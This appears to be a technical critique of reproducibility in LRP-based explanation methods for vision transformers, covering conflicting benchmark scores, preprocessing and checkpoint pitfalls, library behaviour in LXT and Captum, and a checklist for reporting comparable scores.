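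The one odd score is Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which HiLRP's main comparison relies on. The September paper's text gives it as 0.551, which could not come from 50 or 100 images. A separate run in the same paper, on 1,000 images, gave 0.518. Grad-CAM does badly on this network by any of these figures, but they can't all come from the same experiment.

The stated preprocessing doesn't fit the matching scores either. The August paper reports standardizing every image with ImageNet's colour statistics, while the September paper reports using each model's own. This difference should greatly change the scores on MobileViT v2, which barely works with ImageNet's statistics, yet ten methods have exactly the same scores on that model in both papers. The matching scores also confirm that the September paper uses boxes as the target.

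AttnLRP's change from 0.83 to 0.78 on ViT-B/16 is within the sampling error of a 100-image test. The larger discrepancy is on the other six transformers, where the August paper leaves AttnLRP's scores blank and the September paper reports scores from 0.80 to 0.98. Those September scores are for the generic fallback, which the August paper chose not to score. The September paper's main results table labels them "AttnLRP", and the explanation comes later, in the section on conservation. Citing the table's 0.98 for Swin-B as an AttnLRP score would be misleading, because the same group had called AttnLRP undefined on Swin a month earlier.

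GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the image and a reference image. Its drop of 0.22 on EfficientViT-B1 is too large for sampling error on 100 images. Preprocessing can't explain it, because EfficientViT isn't among the networks that the September paper lists as needing different colour statistics. The August paper gives stability and sparseness to three decimals, but all 14 of GradientSHAP's entries for the transformers end in zero, which suggests they were recorded separately and with less precision. Neither paper explains the change.

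The current version of the HiLRP paper reports the same headline scores on EfficientViT as the first version. Only the first version has a reproducibility section, which gives the software versions, random seeds and preprocessing.

Scores also vary within the first version. HiLRP with γ = 0.25 scores 0.96 on Swin-B in the main comparison, 0.955 in a test of the propagation rules and 0.99 in a test of γ. With γ = 0, the two tests give 0.56 and 0.66. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the differences to a different subset of images and to applying γ to convolutions as well in the second test. But according to the reproducibility section, every smaller experiment uses the first images of one fixed set. If so, the main comparison and the test of γ used the same images, since each reportedly used 100.

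### Preprocessing and checkpoints

Image colours can be scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Normalising them with ImageNet's statistics changes that range to about −2.12 to 2.25 in the red channel. The ViT-B/16 checkpoint in the HiLRP paper takes inputs from −1 to 1, so using ImageNet's statistics more than doubles the contrast of its input. MobileViT takes inputs from 0 to 1, so the same normalisation turns every dark pixel into negative values, which never occurred in its training. The program still returns a heatmap when the scaling is wrong, so the best check is to measure the network's accuracy on the test images before explaining any predictions.

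Correct preprocessing can still leave an ambiguity for LRP. Nishankar and colleagues store all images with ImageNet's statistics and convert them inside each model. For MobileViT's red channel the conversion is

u = 0.229x + 0.485

where x is the stored value and u is the value the network expects. This step is a small linear layer with a bias, and the bias absorbs relevance. Suppose the class score has a slope of 1 with respect to u at two pixels, one white and one black. If the experimenter reads the map off at u, the pixels get relevances of 1 and 0. If the experimenter reads it off at x, as the paper's algorithm appears to do, they get about 0.515 and −0.485. The network and its prediction are the same in both cases, but the heatmap and its total are different.

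Nishankar and colleagues warn that a bare architecture name in timm can load different default weights from one release to the next. Only the full identifier, which includes a tag for the pretrained weights, fixes the checkpoint. Image size can differ too. MobileViT v2's checkpoint was made for 256-pixel images, but they ran it at 224 pixels to match the other networks.

### The layer that Grad-CAM reads

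LRP papers usually include Grad-CAM as a baseline, and its scores depend on which layer supplies the features. The last feature map is the natural choice on a convolutional network, but on ViT-B/16 it produces a Grad-CAM map that is zero everywhere. The classifier uses only the class token, which the patch tokens can no longer influence after the last attention block, so the gradient with respect to the patch tokens is zero. The usual fix is to take the features from just before that block.

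Nishankar and colleagues got two conflicting stability scores for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, one from a public library and one from their own minimal implementation. The table compares the two implementations on every backbone, and lower scores mean steadier maps.

| Backbone | Public library | Own implementation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.273 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.939 | 0.27 |
| Swin-B | 0.204 | 0.20 |
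| PVT v2 | 0.182 | 0.20 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.289 | 0.29 |
| MobileViT v2 | 0.211 | 0.23 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 1.194 | 1.49 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 1.700 | 1.48 |

The two Grad-CAM implementations agree fairly well on every network except ViT-B/16, where their scores differ by a factor of seven. On that network, Grad-CAM is the ninth steadiest of the 13 methods by the first score, well behind AttnLRP at 0.926, but would be third by the second, well ahead of AttnLRP. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to the software and the choice of layer, but they describe both implementations as using the same layer, the normalization at the start of the last block, so the cause remains unclear. The second run also used 100 images instead of 1,000, but that alone is unlikely to produce such a gap on one network and almost none on the others.

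### Patches that miss their target or reach too far

Most LRP software for transformers works by patching, which means replacing parts of a model's code while the program runs. The patched network makes the same predictions, but an ordinary gradient computation returns relevance scores instead of gradients. Patching is fast and convenient, but it can produce wrong relevance scores without changing the model's accuracy.

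A code patch can fail to reach the layers it is meant to change, as happened with timm's own normalization layers. When this happens, the relevance sums to zero, but the map often still peaks on the object. The remedy is to patch the exact class that each model uses and then check which code ran.

Fast attention code creates a similar problem. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists several optimized versions of attention, including one that divides the computation into small blocks. Such code can produce the output without storing the full table of attention weights, and Hugging Face makes returning the weights optional. Attention rollout cannot be computed without them. CP-LRP needs to hold the weights constant after the softmax and before they multiply the values, which is not possible when a single fused operation does both steps. If the program falls back on the plain gradient,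 switching between the AttnLRP and CP-LRP rules leaves the map exactly the same. Checking for this requires comparing the maps themselves, because different maps can have nearly equal scores, as the two rules did on Swin-B.

Patching a model for LRP alters its gradients, which also distorts baselines such as SmoothGrad if the experimenter computes them on the patched model. Nishankar and colleagues found that this reduced the plain gradient's agreement with Shapley values from 0.21 to 0.08 and SmoothGrad's from 0.31 to 0.12, while HiLRP's stayed the same. They therefore computed the baselines for that experiment on a separate, unpatched copy. Without this precaution, a comparison would make any new LRP method look better than it is.

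The same mistake could explain why GradientSHAP's pointing scores fell on all seven transformers but stayed at 0.92 on ResNet-50, where the HiLRP paper ran no LRP. Rerunning the method with different settings on only the transformers could also produce this pattern, and the published details aren't enough to tell which happened.

### What LXT and Captum support

AttnLRP's developers distribute their method in a library called LXT. The only vision model on its list of supported models, which they describe as incomplete, is the ViT from torchvision, PyTorch's collection of vision models. Nishankar and colleagues took all their networks from timm instead. Even for supported models, LXT's developers warn that model libraries change regularly and that the changes break LXT's connections to them. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the documentation page for LXT 2.1, therefore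 lists the exact versions of Python, PyTorch and Hugging Face's library that they tested.

LXT contains two implementations of AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues used the slower one, which computes each relevance rule explicitly, for their 2024 paper. The developers no longer maintain it and recommend the faster one, which is based on patched gradients. In LXT's *Quickstart*, they describe the two as identical. That should hold for rules inside the attention block, but results on a vision transformer also depend on γ, which has no standard value in LXT.

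The gamma rule isn't part of LXT. The *Quickstart* takes it from another library, zennit, to reduce noise, so someone who installs only LXT and applies its patch gets AttnLRP with γ = 0. The *Quickstart* says that γ needs tuning for each layer, but for simplicity it tries three values for convolutions (0.1, 0.25 and 100) and five for linear layers (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1). The user picks a setting by looking at the resulting 15 heatmaps of one photograph of a cat and a dog. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* does the same for a larger model, with 0.5 in place of 0.25.

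Choosing settings by eye is reasonable for a tutorial, but two careful users could end up with different methods under the same name. Like tuning for localization, it also biases the choice towards maps that highlight the object. HiLRP's standard setting for linear layers, 0.25, isn't among the five values in the tutorials.

Differences of this kind may explain part of the spread in AttnLRP's scores on ViT-B/16. AttnLRP scored 0.83 in the August paper, which describes it with the basic rule for linear layers. Its softmax rule scored 0.90 when used within HiLRP, which uses γ = 0.25. The September paper gives a separate AttnLRP score of 0.78 but does not state γ for that network.

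Users can also choose which output to explain. LXT's *Quickstart* warns that a heatmap's signs can sometimes flip for GPT-2, a language model whose logits are mostly negative. It recommends a contrastive explanation, which starts the backward pass with 1 at the chosen class and −1/N at every other class, where N is the number of classes. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the result is roughly the map for the chosen class, such as "koala", minus the average map over all classes. Evidence that raises every class equally cancels out, so a contrastive map and an ordinary one can differ even with the same rules and weights.

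The version of LRP in Captum, a general library of attribution methods for PyTorch, stops with an error on any type of layer it has no rule for. In August, Nishankar and colleagues found that it ran on none of their eight backbones and that each family of networks contained a different unsupported layer, and they left it out of their results. A blank entry for "LRP" in a table may therefore mean only that one implementation could not run. The error is safer than LXT's behaviour on an unsupported network, where LXT substitutes plain gradients for the missing rules and still produces a plausible heatmap.

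### What a comparable score needs

Someone who publishes a score for an LRP method should report:

- the full identifier of the checkpoint, including the tag for its pretrained weights;
- the image size and colour statistics, the network's accuracy with them, and whether the map belongs to the image before or after any conversion inside the model;
- the rule for each type of operation, the values of γ for linear and convolutional layers, how the experimenter chose them, and the versions of the software;
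- the class, which may be the predicted or the labelled one, and whether the map explains its logit, its probability or a contrast with other classes;
- the exact test, which for the pointing game means box or outline, any tolerance, and signed or absolute values;
- the scores of a random point and of the image centre on the same photographs;
- the number of images behind each score, preferably with the number of hits;
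- the sum of the relevance divided by the score it explains.

The score expected by chance can be reported inconsistently even within one paper. The first version of the HiLRP paper gives the average object area, which sets this score, as 0.591 in one place and 0.65 in another. HiLRP's score of 0.70 on ViT-B is therefore either 0.11 or 0.05 above chance, depending on which figure is used.

The relevance sum can only be computed from the raw map. LXT's examples divide each map by its largest absolute value before drawing it, and the August benchmark takes absolute values and rescales them to between 0 and 1. Both procedures make maps easier to display or compare, but they discard the information needed to recover the original sum.

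HiLRP gives most of this information for its score of 0.96 on Swin-B, though it is scattered through the paper. The score is for 100 images, with boxes as targets, constant attention weights and γ = 0.25. A random point scores 0.61, the image centre scores 0.97, and the relevance sum is 0.77 of the logit. The text doesn't include the checkpoint's tag and refers readers to the configuration files for it.
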